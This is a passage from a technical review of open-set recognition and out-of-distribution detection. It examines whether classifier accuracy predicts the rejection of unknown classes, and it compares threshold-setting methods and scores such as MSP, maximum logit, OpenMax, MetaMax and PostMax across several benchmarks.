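Other researchers treat the difference between known and unknown as a matter of degree. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares the problem to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand turns a collection of grains into a heap. It sorts test images by how much semantic and covariate shift they show. Most detectors improved markedly as the semantic shift grew, but some also flagged images whose appearance had changed greatly. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic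 Difference Space* (2024) also varies the training task, testing detectors on labels of different granularity. In the pet example, the detectors would be tested once with breeds as the classes and once with dogs and cats.

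## Cases where accuracy and rejection come apart

Two classifiers can be equally accurate on their known classes and still differ in how well they reject unknown ones. On the bird species of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the plain classifier and ARPL were within 0.3 points in accuracy but almost five points apart in AUROC on the easy unknowns. How much a case like this counts against the link between accuracy and rejection depends on what else differed between the classifiers, and on whether the unknown images showed new classes or simply looked unlike the training images.

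### Changes in training

Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, made a CIFAR-10 network slightly more accurate but much worse at detecting unfamiliar datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that it also harms open-set recognition, but their results for new classes do not show this. They also tested two other changes that can be compared in the same way. One replaces 100 epochs of ARPL+CS training with 600 epochs and a smoother learning rate schedule. The other adds Outlier Exposure to a plain classifier, using web photographs from YFCC15M as the outliers.

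The table shows how each choice changed accuracy and then AUROC with the maximum logit, in percentage points. The first row is for a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested against six other datasets. The other rows are for the standard OSR benchmarks.

| Test | Mixup | Longer ARPL+CS training | Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar datasets | +0.4 / −7.8 | −2.0 / +4.9 | 0.0 / +3.2 |
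| CIFAR10 | +0.3 / +0.3 | −0.2 / −0.1 | +0.4 / −2.2 |
| CIFAR+10 | +0.2 / +0.4 | −1.0 / −1.4 | +1.2 / −2.2 |
| CIFAR+50 | +0.1 / +0.4 | −1.1 / −1.6 | +0.5 / −2.6 |
| TinyImageNet | +0.4 / +0.2 | +1.8 / +2.3 | +3.9 / +0.1 |

With Mixup and with longer ARPL+CS training, accuracy and AUROC moved in opposite directions on the unfamiliar datasets but in the same direction on all four OSR benchmarks. The benchmark changes from Mixup are too small to mean much. Longer ARPL+CS training had larger effects, with accuracy and AUROC both falling on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 and both rising on TinyImageNet. These two cases are good evidence that accuracy can be a misleading guide to AUROC on unfamiliar datasets, but they are no evidence against the link between accuracy and AUROC for new classes.

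Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lower activations, but this is probably only part of the explanation, because AUROC also fell with MSP, from 93.4% to 87.8%, and MSP does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The drop also varied widely between datasets. With the maximum logit, AUROC fell from 91.5% to 79.6% against photographs of textures, but only from 96.9% to 95.0% against one set of scenes.

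Outlier Exposure is the stronger counterexample because it made the plain classifier more accurate on all four OSR benchmarks but lowered AUROC by more than two points on three of them. On TinyImageNet, accuracy rose 3.9 points while AUROC barely rose. The web photographs used as outliers look unlike CIFAR images, so the network may have learned to give low confidence to images in an unfamiliar style. That would help it reject images from other datasets, but not new classes photographed in the familiar style.

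### Label smoothing among similar classes

Label smoothing raised AUROC on TinyImageNet far more than its effect on accuracy would predict. *SmoothOperator* tests whether smoothing also helps on fine-grained classes. The networks learn by supervised contrastive learning, which places images of the same class close together in feature space and images of different classes apart. A linear classifier is then trained on those features. The table gives the AUROC with MSP, averaged over three training runs.

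| Dataset | Easy unknowns, no smoothing | Easy unknowns, smoothing | Hard unknowns, no smoothing | Hard unknowns, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 76.7% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Aircraft | 77.1% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| Cars | 86.4% | 88.5% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Smoothing helped with easy unknowns in every dataset, but it helped with hard unknowns only in the bird dataset. A network's accuracy on its known classes does not depend on which unknowns it is tested with, so a change in accuracy cannot by itself explain why smoothing helped with the easy unknown aircraft but not the hard ones. The small drop on hard aircraft is within the variation between runs.

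The paper's analysis of the training loss offers a partial explanation. Take a version of the method that gives each class k a centre μ_k. Both the centres and the image's features z have length 1, and τ is a constant. The main part of the loss for an image splits into two terms:

- alignment: (1/2τ) Σ_k S_k ‖z − μ_k‖²
- uniformity: log Σ_k exp(−‖z − μ_k‖² / 2τ)

Here S_k is the target probability for class k. Without smoothing, S_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, so the alignment term pulls the image only towards its own class centre. With a smoothing value ε and C classes, a share ε(1 − 1/C) of that pull is split equally among the other centres. For 100 bird species and ε = 0.3, this share is 29.7%. The uniformity term, which pushes the image away from the centres, does not contain the targets, so smoothing does not change it.

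Smoothing therefore weakens the force that holds each class together. That may do little harm when the unknown classes are far away, and more when one is right next to a known class. But smoothing also helped with the hard birds, which doesn't fit this explanation.

*SmoothOperator*'s own method sets the amount of smoothing for each image separately:

ε_i = 2ε / (1 + exp(|α| u_i))

where u_i is the highest probability that the network gives to a wrong class minus the probability it gives to the right one, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With ε = 0.3 and α = 3, an image with u_i = −0.9, which the network classifies easily, gets a smoothing value of 0.56. An ambiguous image with u_i = 0.1 gets 0.26. Accuracy and AUROC mostly rose together when the paper added this to existing training methods, and the exceptions were small.

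Two of those existing methods provide a clearer example. On aircraft, SpHOR-Lite, which trains with class centres, was more accurate than supervised contrastive learning (83.5% versus 81.2%). But with MSP, it had a lower AUROC on the easy unknowns (75.5% versus 80.3%).

The contrastive network was less accurate than SpHOR-Lite but better at rejection, seemingly mainly because the lengths of its feature vectors carried more information about novelty. When the feature norm alone was the rejection score, the AUROC was 63.5% for SpHOR-Lite and 77.6% for the contrastive network. When the score was the maximum logit divided by the feature norm, the two were within a point of each other, at 81.0% and 81.9%.

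### Does the link reverse on large datasets?

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy and OOD detection are inversely correlated on large datasets, but their published results do not establish this. The accompanying plot compares OSR performance with OOD performance, and neither axis is accuracy. Their ImageNet tables list the same two accuracies, 63.05% and 76.13%, for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, a ResNet-50 with ARPL training and a DenseNet-121. The AUROCs for the DenseNet and ResNet-50 with ordinary training are also identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

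Even a real inverse correlation would be hard to interpret, because most of the large-scale OOD tests contain no new classes. ImageNet-C contains photographs of known classes with added noise, blur or simulated weather, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other artistic versions of known classes. A better classifier may recognise more of these images and so give them higher scores, which lowers the AUROC.

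Wang and colleagues propose another measure for this situation, outlier-aware accuracy. An accepted image counts as a success if its label is right, and a rejected image with changed appearance counts as a success if the classifier would have mislabelled it. With an ordinary network, the maximum logit was better than MSP at detecting changed appearance, with an AUROC of 77.3% against 72.6%. But its outlier-aware accuracy, averaged over all thresholds, was slightly lower, at 0.658 against 0.661.

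At ImageNet scale, the evidence suggests that more accurate classifiers still tend to be better at rejecting new classes, but the link is weaker. Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65. If accuracy and rejection roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the more accurate of two randomly chosen classifiers would also be better at rejection about 73% of the time. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, where the correlation was weaker, this falls to between 62% and 65%, so accuracy is a weak guide for choosing between two strong models. The link also depends on the rejection score, since it disappeared on NINCO when Bitterwolf and colleagues used the best detector for each model.

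### Pre-training and classes given by name

Pre-training can improve rejection without improving accuracy as much, because it can teach a network about classes that the accuracy test leaves out. Suppose two moth classifiers are both 90% accurate on the same 50 species, but only one was pre-trained on a collection that included the species that now appear as unknowns. That classifier may give the new species features that differ clearly from those of the known ones, while the other was never trained to distinguish them. This is probably why one vision transformer in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet test rejected unknown classes better than its accuracy predicted.

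A result like that is a fair way to evaluate the whole system, but it is a poor test of whether accuracy leads to better rejection. The word "unknown" is also misleading here, because the species is missing only from the last stage of training.

The problem is more pronounced for CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and can classify without any training on the user's classes. The user supplies a list of class names, and CLIP compares the image with a short text about each one. If the list contains only "hawkmoth" and "tiger moth", a photograph of an emperor moth belongs to an unknown class, even if CLIP's training data included thousands of emperor moths. Adding "emperor moth" to the list makes the class known without changing the network. The choice of names therefore affects both accuracy and which classes the system should reject.

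Wang and colleagues tested CLIP in three forms. The zero-shot form uses only class names, the fine-tuned form continues training the network, and the linear probe trains a new linear layer on fixed features. The linear probe followed the trend they had fitted between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection performance for other methods, but the zero-shot and fine-tuned forms did not. That trend does not involve accuracy, so the result shows only that performance on one kind of rejection predicted performance on the other less well for those two forms.

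Zero-shot CLIP may also behave differently from an ordinary classifier, because it compares image and text by the cosine between their vectors, which ignores the vectors' length. Known classes produce longer features in an ordinary classifier, but greater length cannot raise a cosine score.

### Equal accuracy on network traffic

The widest gap in rejection between similarly accurate models comes from network security, where the unknown classes are new kinds of attack. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) used Lycos2017, a set of about 1.8 million network traffic records. They trained models on normal traffic and 11 kinds of attack, and withheld two others, SQL injection and Heartbleed.

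Their own method, CLOSR, gives each known class its own projection of the features onto a sphere. For two projected records, the distance is d = (1 − cos)/2, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. For each member of the class, the loss is

(average of d² to other members) + (average of (1 − d)² to non-members)

Training gathers the members at one point and sends everything else towards the opposite side. Wilkie and colleagues expect an unknown attack to lie in a fairly random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so the attack should be close to neither side.

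| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSR | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Separate anomaly detector and classifier | 99.7% | 80.1% |
| CROSR | 99.5% | 74.8% |
| Siamese network | 99.8% | 72.1% |
| OpenMax | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| DOC | 99.6% | 57.0% |

The accuracies are within 0.3 points, while the AUROCs range over 40 points. The Siamese network, which learns whether two records belong to the same class, was the most accurate method but only fourth best at rejection. Wilkie and colleagues got the best result on both measures by combining the Siamese network's class labels with CLOSR's rejection scores.

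CLOSR's advantage in rejection came with worse classification of the known classes, which the accuracy figures make look negligible because more than a million of the records are normal traffic. Its precision on the known classes was 81.8%, against 91.1% for the Siamese network, and its false positive rate was 0.53%, against 0.07%, a difference that a security team would notice.

In a simpler test from the same study, Wilkie and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to separate attacks from normal traffic. Its AUROC averaged 99.96% for the known attacks and was 99.6% for SQL injection, but it was only 7.2% for Heartbleed. This means the network rated a Heartbleed record as less suspicious than a normal one about 93% of the time. Its boundary between normal traffic and the known attacks evidently left Heartbleed on the normal side, much as a linear SVM can leave a raccoon on the dog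 side.

These results are strong evidence that near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee rejection, but weaker evidence for the ranking of the methods. Averaging each result over 20 training runs reduces the noise from training, but every run used the same two withheld attacks, and a different pair could change the ranking.

### A trade-off in video recognition

Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, give a model five example videos for each of five actions, then ask whether another video shows one of those actions. Across five datasets, they report correlations of 0.84 to 0.99 between accuracy and rejection for two models, STRM and SAFSAR. Like the first correlation Vaze and colleagues reported, these were calculated across easy and hard datasets together, which can inflate them.

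Comparisons within one dataset are more informative. On NTURGBD, a collection of human-action videos, STRM was more accurate than SAFSAR (95.1% against 91.6%) but had a lower AUROC (74.7% against 91.4%). Part of the AUROC difference may come from the rejection scores, since Berti and colleagues used MSP for STRM and the maximum logit for SAFSAR. On another dataset, SAFSAR did better with the maximum logit than with MSP.

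They then trained STRM in three ways, each using videos of other actions as unknown examples. This comparison keeps the model and dataset fixed.

| Training of STRM | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.7% |
| Equal probabilities for unknown videos | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| Extra class for unknown videos | 85.7% | 80.3% |
| FR-Disc | 93.3% | 92.3% |

All three methods improved rejection and lowered accuracy. FR-Disc adds a small network trained to predict whether a video matches the closest known action from the difference between their features. It raised AUROC by 17.6 points and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

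The trade-off does not always occur. FR-Disc raised SAFSAR's accuracy on the same dataset from 91.6% to 95.5% and its AUROC from 91.4% to 94.3%. On SSv2, a dataset of people handling objects, FR-Disc raised STRM's AUROC by almost nine points but hardly changed its accuracy.

These gains may not show that training for rejection adds something that accuracy does not, because Berti and colleagues used STRM's original training settings, which its designers chose for accuracy alone. On TinyImageNet, most of the apparent advantage of purpose-built methods disappeared once the plain classifier had better training and a better score. Nobody has tested whether the same changes would close the gap here.

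### When accuracy has nowhere left to go

Accuracy is also uninformative when nearly every answer is right. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (BC, Chaudhary and Nepal, 2026) identifies cattle from the pattern of ridges on their noses. The system stores an average feature vector for each enrolled animal and matches a new photograph to the closest one, or rejects the photograph if none is close enough.

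One study compared its own network with MegaDescriptor-L, a large model pre-trained on wildlife images. Accuracy on enrolled animals was 99.5% for the study's network and 99.9% for MegaDescriptor-L. When the rejection threshold was set so that the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection were equal, that error rate was 2.8% for the study's network and 1.6% for MegaDescriptor-L.

MegaDescriptor-L was better on both accuracy and rejection, but accuracy is too coarse here to measure the difference. Each test used roughly 580 photographs of enrolled animals, so accuracies of 99.5% and 99.9% correspond to about three mistakes and one. The error rates for rejection allow a finer comparison, although their confidence intervals still overlap slightly.

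In other results from the study, accuracy and rejection performance did not move together. With MegaDescriptor-L's features fixed, BC and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with OpenMax as the rejection score. At a setting that accepted 1% of strangers, the share of enrolled animals accepted and correctly identified fell from 98.1% to 90.3%. MegaDescriptor-L was also more accurate than their own network, but its threshold was less reliable. A threshold meant to accept 1% of strangers accepted 2.44% with MegaDescriptor-L and 1.03% with their network.

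Mistakes in the test can make an accurate model appear worse at rejecting unknowns than it is. An early version of one animal-identification system identified only 23.8% of enrolled animals at a setting meant to accept one stranger in a thousand. Some "unknown" animals had been in the training data, and 19 animals appeared under two names, so the system could match a supposed stranger perfectly to its own earlier photographs. After these and other faults were corrected, the system identified 93.6%. It is worth checking for duplicates before attributing an accurate model's poor rejection to the model itself.

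### Middling accuracy on seizure types

Low accuracy does not explain every failure of rejection either. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* attributes weak rejection to the classifier's moderate accuracy. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the accuracy of the single pre-trained model it used. The closest it came was training in four rounds, each time on three of four common seizure types with the fourth withheld.

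The table gives accuracy on the three remaining types and AUROC for the withheld one, using the energy score on patients the network had not seen. The third column, calculated from the study's average test-set sizes, gives the accuracy of a classifier that always answers with the most common remaining type.

| Withheld type | Accuracy | Always the most common type | AUROC for the withheld type |
|---|---|---|---|
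| Focal non-specific | 74% | 91% | 53% |
| Generalized non-specific | 72% | 87% | 60% |
| Complex partial | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| Tonic-clonic | 55% | 59% | 64% |

Rejection was worst in the most accurate round and best in the least accurate one. This doesn't show that accuracy harms rejection, because each round has a different unknown class and the tonic-clonic result comes from only about ten patients. The accuracies are also a poor measure of the features, because they mostly follow how unbalanced the remaining types are. In every round, always choosing the most common type would have been more accurate. Training gives rare types extra weight, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

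The pattern differs for a second set of unknowns, four rare seizure types. In the round without generalized non-specific seizures, accuracy was 72% and the AUROC for these unknowns reached 78%. In the round without tonic-clonic seizures, accuracy was 55% and the AUROC was between 48% and 55%. Results from the same networks therefore appear to support the link between accuracy and rejection with this set of unknowns and contradict it with the first.

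Some of the apparent rejection of unknown seizure types may be a reaction to unfamiliar patients' brain activity. When generalized non-specific seizures were withheld, the AUROC was 60% for patients the network had never seen, but 51% for patients whose other seizures were in its training data. There is little reason to expect accuracy on known seizure types to predict a reaction to unfamiliar patients. All the patients with rare seizure types were also new to the classifier, so the higher AUROCs for those types may have the same cause.

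## Setting the rejection threshold, and what extreme-value fits still add

AUROC measures how well a score ranks known inputs above unknown ones. A working system also has to accept or reject each input, so someone has to choose a threshold, usually before seeing any unknown inputs.

### How often a rejection is right

Suppose 10,000 moths fly past the ecologist's camera, and 1 in 100 belongs to an unknown species. A threshold that rejects 40% of the unknown moths and 5% of the known ones would reject 40 unknown moths and 495 known ones. Only about 7% of the 535 rejected moths would belong to unknown species. If half of the 10,000 moths were unknown, that share would be 89% at the same threshold.

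These rates are realistic. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, tested Hiera-H, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, against photographs of scenes. With an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, the network rejected 40% of the scenes. Its AUROC, which does not depend on how common unknown inputs are, was 83%.

Whether 7% precision is good enough depends on how the rejections are used. An expert may be willing to check 535 rejected photographs to find the 40 that show new species, but an automatic moth count would lose 495 good records. For half of the rejections to be correct at the same catch rate, the threshold could reject only 0.4% of the known moths.

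### Choosing the cut-off

The simplest rule is to set the threshold so that a fixed share of known data is accepted. The ecologist scores a few thousand photographs of known species and sets the threshold at the score that 95% of them exceed. These photographs should not be from the training set, because a network tends to score its training images higher.

Setting the threshold to accept a fixed share of known inputs requires no unknown inputs, but it doesn't control how many unknown inputs are accepted. On Hiera-H with MSP, a threshold that accepted 95% of known inputs also accepted 37% of the unknown plants and animals from iNaturalist and 64% of the images from the Semantic Shift Benchmark's easy ImageNet classes.

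The other common approach uses surrogate unknowns, classes that stand in for the ones the system will meet. The ecologist could use moths from a neighbouring region or leave some known species out of training. If p_u is the expected share of unknown inputs, a natural choice is the threshold θ that minimises

(1 − p_u) · P(known input rejected) + p_u · P(unknown input accepted)

Oza and Patel set C2AE's threshold this way, with modelled reconstruction errors in place of surrogate images.

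### Operational open-set accuracy

Cruz and colleagues argue that a measure for OSR should include the choice of threshold. Their operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) starts from the accuracy at a threshold θ:

OSA(θ) = α · CCR(θ) + (1 − α) · URR(θ)

CCR is the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, as in OSCR. URR is the share of unknown inputs that it rejects, and α is the weight on known inputs. The procedure has two steps:

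1. On a validation set of known images and surrogate unknowns, find the θ with the highest OSA.
2. Keep that θ and compute OSA on new known images and different unknown classes. The result is the OOSA.

The weight α matters a great deal when unknowns are rare. Suppose the moth classifier names 90% of known moths correctly when it rejects nothing, and a threshold lowers this to 87% while rejecting 40% of unknown moths. If α is 0.5, the threshold raises OSA from 0.45 to 0.635, but if α is 0.99, to match the 1 in 100 moths that are unknown, it lowers OSA from 0.891 to 0.865. Rejecting nothing would then give the higher total accuracy, even if the ecologist set up the camera to find new species. To make the threshold score better, the ecologist would have to give unknown moths more weight than their 1% share.

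In most experiments, Cruz and colleagues set α to the share of known images, but they also tried other weights when choosing the threshold for Hiera-H. With α at 0.20, MSP and the maximum logit both averaged 0.53 over seven test sets. Both methods had apparently rejected every image, which would also score 0.53 because that is the average share of unknown images in those sets.

The main objection to OOSA is that it needs a surrogate set, although in OSR nobody knows what the unknowns will look like. Cruz and colleagues accept that the threshold depends on how well the surrogates represent the real unknowns, and on the proportion of each kind of input. An OOSA figure therefore depends on a guess about the unknowns as well as on the classifier and the score. AUROC requires no such guess, but only because it does not evaluate a specific threshold.

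Comparing scores by their sensitivity to the threshold can also mislead. In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026), MSP and the maximum logit had nearly the same OOSA on the language model BERT, at 0.320 and 0.319. MSP did much worse once the threshold exceeded 0.2, while the maximum logit's performance barely changed for thresholds between 0 and 1. Logits are often well above 1, so thresholds in that range may have been too low to reject anything.

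### MetaMax: a curve for the wrong classes

Where OpenMax models distances, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *MetaMax*, return to the older meta-recognition idea of fitting the scores of wrong answers. For each known class j:

1. Run the training images of class j through the network, collect their logits and discard the logit for j itself. With N images and K classes, this leaves N(K − 1) scores for wrong classes.
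2. Fit a Weibull distribution to the highest q of these scores.

For a new image:

3. Select the β classes with the highest logits. Leave the top logit as it is, and reduce each of the others by an amount that depends on its rank and on the Weibull curve for its class.
4. Give the total amount removed to "unknown", apply softmax, and reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability.

MetaMax needs no class means or distances, and each training image supplies K − 1 values for the fit instead of one. Because the top logit is left unchanged, the "unknown" score can exceed it only if the total moved from the other logits is larger. With logits (8, 5, 1), this is impossible, since the other two add up to 6. With (5, 4, 4), the "unknown" score could in principle be as high as 8. The method therefore rejects images on which several classes score nearly as high as the top class.

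The published algorithm is odd in two ways. Its multiplier contains the same exponential as the misprint in the OpenMax paper, so it takes the largest fraction from runners-up with low scores. The curve for class j describes the scores other classes receive on images of j, but step 3 applies it to the score for j. It is unclear from the paper whether the experiments used the algorithm as printed.

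With DenseNet, MetaMax had an AUROC of 93.8% on CIFAR10 and 84.6% on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues' well-trained plain classifier had reached 93.6% and 83.0% with a smaller network. Lyu and colleagues' AUROC comparison does not include a plain DenseNet, so MetaMax's small lead could come entirely from the larger network. They do report that MetaMax beats both OpenMax and the unmodified network on F1-score.

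### PostMax: dividing by the feature norm

PostMax, which Cruz and colleagues introduced along with OOSA, fits a single curve for all classes:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Divide each image's highest logit by its feature norm: ℓ = max_c z_c / ‖F(x)‖.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to all these values. Its cumulative form is Ψ(ℓ) = 1 − (1 + ξ(ℓ − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ), where μ sets the starting point, σ the spread and ξ the shape.
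4. For a new image, compute ℓ and use Ψ(ℓ) as the score. Reject the image if the score is below the threshold.

The division is based on Cruz and colleagues' finding that unknown images have longer feature vectors than known ones in large ImageNet networks, the opposite of the pattern on small benchmarks. In one example, 20 images of a known class had an average norm of 3.48, while unknown images that the network assigned to that class averaged between 5.26 and 5.92. Multiplying the average norms by the average values of ℓ gives logits of roughly 9 for the known images and 8 to 10 for the unknown ones, so the raw logits barely separate the two groups. After division, the known images averaged 2.64 and the unknown ones between 1.49 and 1.84.

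Cruz and colleagues suggest that small responses to an unknown image can add up to a long feature vector in a network with many classes. They recommend multiplying by the norm instead if a preliminary test shows that unknowns have shorter vectors. That test again needs examples of unknowns.

The table gives results for Hiera-H, with thresholds chosen using the benchmark's hard ImageNet classes as surrogates.

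| Unknown images | PostMax, AUROC | MSP, AUROC | Maximum logit, AUROC | PostMax, OOSA | MSP, OOSA | Maximum logit, OOSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 96% | 92% | 88% | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| NINCO | 87% | 83% | 79% | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.707 |
| OpenImage-O | 95% | 88% | 80% | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.745 |
| Places | 89% | 83% | 75% | 0.785 | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet, easy classes | 86% | 79% | 72% | 0.818 | 0.740 | 0.662 |

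PostMax leads in every row, and the maximum logit comes last, although it was the better score on the small benchmarks. On NINCO, PostMax leads MSP by four points in AUROC but by almost nothing in OOSA.

A poor choice of surrogates can change which method scores higher. When Cruz and colleagues chose the threshold with the easy ImageNet classes and tested on the hard ones, PostMax ranked images better than MSP, with an AUROC of 77% against 73%, but its OOSA was lower, at 0.634 against 0.673. The share of unknown images also rose, from half when the threshold was chosen to 83% in the test set, so rejecting every image would have given an OOSA of 0.83.

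PostMax's gains come from the division, not the extreme-value curve. Ψ rises with ℓ and is the same for every class, so it keeps the images in the same order, and every threshold on Ψ matches a threshold on ℓ. Apart from ties where the curve flattens at 0 or 1, AUROC and OOSA would be the same without step 3.

van den Bergh and colleagues found that PostMax also did well on ImageNet networks whose unknown images had shorter feature vectors, so long vectors for unknowns cannot be the whole explanation. Dividing by the norm leaves a score that depends mainly on the direction of the features, and direction may be the more reliable signal in large networks. On their CIFAR benchmarks, the plain maximum logit gave the largest gains.

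PostMax does less well on fine-grained classes. On the benchmark's hard aircraft classes, *SmoothOperator* reports an AUROC 0.4 to 2.8 points lower for PostMax than for the maximum logit with all four training methods. On the easy aircraft classes, PostMax scored higher with three of the four.

### OpenMax on newer networks

Cruz and colleagues left OpenMax out of their comparison, calling older techniques "much worse". Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, using ResNet-50 networks and three splits of ImageNet. In the split where unknown images are easiest to reject, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes are devices, vehicles and food. The last three columns give the share of known images that each method accepted and labelled correctly when it accepted a fixed share of unknown images.

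| Score | AUROC | 1 in 1,000 unknowns accepted | 1 in 100 accepted | 1 in 10 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.1% | 7.7% | 31.9% | 55.0% |
| Maximum logit | 96.9% | 14.2% | 50.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenMax | 92.0% | 27.9% | 55.4% | 61.6% |

The maximum logit has the best AUROC, but OpenMax keeps almost twice as many known images when the system can accept only 1 unknown in 1,000. If it can accept 1 in 10, the maximum logit keeps more. Bisgin and colleagues chose OpenMax's settings using images of other four-legged animals as stand-ins for unknowns, which gave it some advantage over the two simple scores, which have no settings to choose.

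The advantage disappeared when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. In the hardest split, OpenMax had an AUROC of 81.0%, MSP 80.1% and the maximum logit 83.6%. OpenMax and MSP could not reach the 1-in-100 level at any threshold, because too many unknown images had the highest possible score. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that no method they tested gave a reasonable improvement over MSP in this split.

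The best settings also undermine the theory behind OpenMax. For networks with ordinary training, the best tail sizes were 750 and 1,000. An ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, so these "tails" include most of the class, and a theorem about extremes no longer applies. Bisgin and colleagues also had to multiply the training distances by 2.0 or 2.3 before fitting the curve. They suspect that distances measured on training images are too small to represent those of new images.

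In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) found even smaller differences between OpenMax and MSP. They trained one classifier on photographs of African animals and another on photographs of Swedish ones, then tested both on other species. Both classifiers used fixed features from BioCLIP 2, a model pre-trained on images of living things that probably included many of the "unknown" species.

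| Score | African animals, AUROC | Swedish animals, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| OpenMax | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| PostMax | 94.2% | 80.6% |

OpenMax was slightly behind MSP on one dataset and slightly ahead on the other. PostMax was the best of the nine methods on the African animals but more than ten points behind MSP on the Swedish ones. Huo and colleagues suggest that PostMax's Pareto curve suits only data like the training data. The curve hardly affects the order of the images, though, so the division by the feature norm is a more likely cause of the poor Swedish result.

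### A scale for each class, and a probability

An extreme-value fit can offer two things that a raw logit lacks. The first is a separate scale for each class. Suppose the top logit is typically 12 for photographs of one moth species and 7 for photographs of another. A single threshold of 8 accepts nearly all photographs of the first species and rejects most of the second. According to *GHOST* (2025), accuracy varies greatly between classes as a system rejects more unknowns. OpenMax can correct for such differences because it fits a separate Weibull curve to each class, whereas PostMax cannot because it fits a single curve to all of them.

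Scaling scores by class doesn't require extreme value theory. The ecologist could set a separate threshold for each species from held-out photographs, if there are enough of them. *GHOST* computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature for each class. It then measures how many standard deviations each of an image's features is from its mean, adds these distances, and divides the top logit by the total. In experiments by van den Bergh and colleagues, the method improved results about equally for ordinary and ARPL training.

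The second is a probability. If PostMax's curve fits well, a value of 0.05 means that about 5% of the correctly classified training images had a lower normalised logit. For a rate like 5%, counting held-out images gives the same information without fitting a curve. A fitted tail is most useful for rates too small to measure by counting, such as rejecting 1 known moth in 100,000 when only 10,000 photographs are available.

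PostMax has weak theoretical support for this use. The theorem behind the Pareto distribution concerns values above a high cut-off, but Cruz and colleagues fit the distribution to all the correctly classified training images. The images PostMax might reject are also at the low end, which the theorem does not describe.

The chance that an input is unknown depends partly on how common unknown inputs are. PostMax's probability, like OpenMax's Weibull value, does not include this base rate, so it is not the chance that an input is unknown. In the moth example, the same rejection is right 7% of the time when 1 moth in 100 is unknown and 89% of the time when half are. A score that does not include the base rate cannot be calibrated for both cases.

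Cruz and colleagues describe PostMax's output as "real probabilities of class inclusion", and Lyu and colleagues call MetaMax a calibration tool. Neither paper checks whether inputs with a given probability are unknown at the matching rate. Bisgin and colleagues plotted the scores of MSP, OpenMax and related methods and found most of them close to 0 or 1, which suggests poor calibration. Once the camera is running, an expert can check a random sample of the rejected moths to estimate directly how many are new species, and this works equally well if the score is a raw logit.

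## Whether novelty detection is a separate capability

Someone who calls novelty detection a by-product of classification may be making any of three claims:

- Rejection needs no training of its own, because a network trained only to classify already rejects as well as one trained for the purpose.
- Rejection needs no features of its own, because the classifier's feature vector already contains the necessary information.
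- Rejection improves automatically as the classifier becomes more accurate.

A classifier can have the features needed to detect novelty without a score that makes good use of them. Its features might capture everything that sets a new moth species apart, while the maximum logit reflects little of that information. Detecting the species would then require a better score, but no new features.

### The by-product argument

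The experiments of Vaze and colleagues suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A well-trained plain classifier, scored by its maximum logit, rejects new classes about as well as the best purpose-built methods.
2. The maximum logit depends only on the classifier's features and its final layer.
3. More accurate classifiers tend to reject better.
4. More accurate classifiers are better calibrated, so their confidence should be low when no known label is right.

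The near-tie with purpose-built methods supports the claim about training, at least for the methods and benchmarks that researchers have compared.

The maximum logit is computed from the classifier's features, so its AUROC of 83% on TinyImageNet shows that the features contain enough information to separate known from novel classes at least that well. The information needed to do better may be missing from the features, or it may be present in a form that the maximum logit doesn't use.

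The correlation between accuracy and open-set performance supports Vaze and colleagues' claim that OSR can "readily improve" with research in ordinary image recognition. But some equally accurate classifiers differ widely in how well they reject unfamiliar images. Across the 56 ResNet-50 networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested, detection improved with accuracy at first, then worsened as accuracy rose further. Their tests covered many kinds of unfamiliar image, so the result is weaker evidence about new classes.

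*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a cleaner test, which used MSP to compare 54 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of images from new classes. AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy among weak and middling models, but the results became more scattered above about 75% accuracy. Models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD draws on, had a much higher AUROC than other models of similar accuracy. Novelty detection therefore tends to improve automatically with accuracy in mediocre classifiers, but less reliably in strong ones.

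The premise about calibration adds little to any of the three claims, because calibration restricts a classifier's confidence only on known classes.

### Red squares, blue squares and a red circle

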